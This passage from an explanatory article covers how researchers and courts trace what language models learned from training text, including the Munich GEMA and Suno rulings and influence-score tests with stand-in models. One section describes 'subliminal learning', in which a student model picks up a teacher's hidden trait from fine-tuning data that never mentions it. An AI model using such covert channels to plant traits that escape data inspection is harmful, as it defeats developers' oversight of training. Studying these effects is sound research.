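A text may have been in a model's training data even if the model can't reproduce it, since models memorize only some of what they process. Developers also train chatbots to be less likely to recite training text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well a membership test detected it, so failure on one test doesn't predict failure on the other.

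The main limitation in tracing facts is that a sentence stating one is often too short to identify its source. Thousands of people could have independently written "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair." If a model went on to recite three paragraphs from a guidebook, that would show that the guidebook's text was in the training data, but the model might still have learned the date from somewhere else.

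### What courts have made of it

In November 2025, a regional court in Munich accepted ChatGPT's output as proof that the model had memorized song lyrics, without any knowledge of the training data. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests, sometimes with small changes (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). OpenAI objected that its model only strings together likely words, but the court ruled that the model contained the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law. The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

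The Munich court reasoned about the evidence much as the researchers did, though it used no fixed minimum length. It had to decide whether the lyrics were in the model, and didn't need to know which copy OpenAI had used. A researcher tracing a lyric to a particular web page would also have to establish which copy was used.

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, an AI music company, and ordered it to disclose revenue from the infringement, as Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026) reports. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores an imperfect copy of the original.

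A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in 2025, holding that Stability AI's model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) write that American courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American cases but had stopped by July 2026.

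The best-known American case is the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. As of November 2, 2026, the judge had not ruled on either side's request for summary judgment (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). OpenAI argued in October that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). This figure comes from one side and reflects how often copying appears in ordinary use. It doesn't measure how much of the newspaper's text the model has memorized, because few users ask for old articles word for word.

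### A smaller model as a stand-in

When the training text is available but the weights are not, a researcher can train a smaller model on the same text and use it to calculate influence scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TRAK, the gradient method described earlier. As in TRAK's original tests, they took random subsets of the data, added up the scores of the examples in each, and compared the totals with the results of retraining the target model on each subset. The table shows the average rank correlation for the 50 subsets they used.

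| Target | Stand-in | Stand-in's size relative to target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | GPT-2 | 100% | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 (text) | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 (text) | A tiny GPT-2-style model | 3% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-9 | 100% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | A smaller ResNet-9 | 25% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | A simple network of another type | 4% | 0.05 |

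A smaller stand-in model with a similar design did almost as well as a copy of the target. One with a different design did much worse, and training the stand-in to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is feasible when the type of network is known. But knowing the type may not be enough, since ResNet-18 belongs to the same family as the target and still did poorly.

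For text, the correlations were low even with a perfect guess of the design. The test was also small, with fewer than 5,000 training examples. GPT-2 scored 0.18 before it had trained on the examples and 0.16 afterwards, so the scores may depend mostly on how the texts relate to each other and much less on what a particular model learned from them.

A stand-in model would suit a company that fine-tunes a closed model on its own documents, since the company has the data but not the weights. A stand-in wouldn't show where Amazon's Nova Pro learned about the Space Needle. A researcher could train one on public web pages and find which pages influenced it most, but Amazon might never have used those pages.

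### Asking the model for its source

The simplest method is to ask the model where it learned a fact. Ordinary training seldom teaches a model to connect a fact with its source, so an answer such as "I learned this from Wikipedia" can sound like a memory without being one.

Huang and colleagues' model had processed fictional documents many times with their titles attached, but it still rarely named the right title for its own answers without special training. Developers don't normally provide that training. Models can also be wrong about more basic facts of their own history. OLMo 2, for example, was wrong about its knowledge cutoff.

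Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on a leading closed model's pretraining, because checking the answers would require the secret training text. A researcher could fine-tune such a model on invented facts, each from a single named document, and then ask it for the sources. But the researcher would still learn little about facts from pretraining, which the model may have processed in hundreds of places.

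A model asked where it learned a fact can also give a plausible answer by guessing. Wikipedia, for example, covers the Space Needle and is a common source of training text. A model that always named Wikipedia would therefore often name a page that supports the fact and was in its training data, but its answer would be very weak evidence of where it learned the fact.

### When the source is another model

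Developers often train one model on text written by another, a practice called distillation. Suppose model A learns about the Space Needle from a travel site and then writes thousands of questions and answers, one of which connects the tower to the 1962 World's Fair. Model B's training data includes these questions and answers but no other text about the tower. The only source for that fact in B's training data is then a sentence written by A rather than by a person.

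A search of B's training text would correctly identify that sentence as B's source. To find the travel site, a researcher would also need A's training text, and A may be a closed model. If A had instead generated a false date, B could learn an error that no person had written. Open models can have the same problem. The responses in the OLMo 2 preference data that Goodfire studied were generated by twenty language models, so even a complete search of that data can lead to a model whose sources are unknown.

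Searching for supporting documents assumes that the training text mentions what the model learned. Experiments on "subliminal learning" in 2025 showed that this isn't always true. In these experiments, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes, researchers took three steps:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. Have it write something unrelated, such as continuations of the sequence "845, 778, 982".
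3. Fine-tune a "student" model on this output, which never mentions the trait.

The student sometimes picked up the trait anyway. It chose cats when asked for its favourite animal and wrote in a playful, cat-obsessed style. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

An exact search for "cat" in the student's fine-tuning data would find nothing. Ranked search, embedding search and entity labels would also miss the connection, because the number sequences aren't about cats in any wording. An influence method might give the sequences high scores, since it compares gradients rather than meanings. But a person reading the top results would see only lists of numbers and could easily dismiss them as noise. Retraining the student on numbers from a teacher without the trait would be a clearer test.

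These experiments passed on a preference, so they don't show that a fact such as the date of the World's Fair could be passed on the same way. The effect may also depend on the training method. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for pretraining, which adjusts all the weights.

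### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and small companies can give a shorter list.

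California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material and whether they used synthetic data.

Neither law requires developers to publish the training text, so a summary isn't enough to trace an individual fact. If a developer lists Wikipedia, the article on the Space Needle was probably in the data, but the summary doesn't show which version the model processed or whether a filter removed it. A small local history site could be missing from the list because it falls outside the top 10%, even if the model learned the fact from it. At most, a summary can help a researcher choose which public sources to search and which texts to train a stand-in model on.

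A court can demand more specific information. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to report how far it had used the nine lyrics, but GEMA had to identify those lyrics first. Someone who starts with a fact and no suspected source has no specific work to ask about. If a developer's summary mentions synthetic data, the source may be another model, and the summary doesn't have to describe that model's training data.
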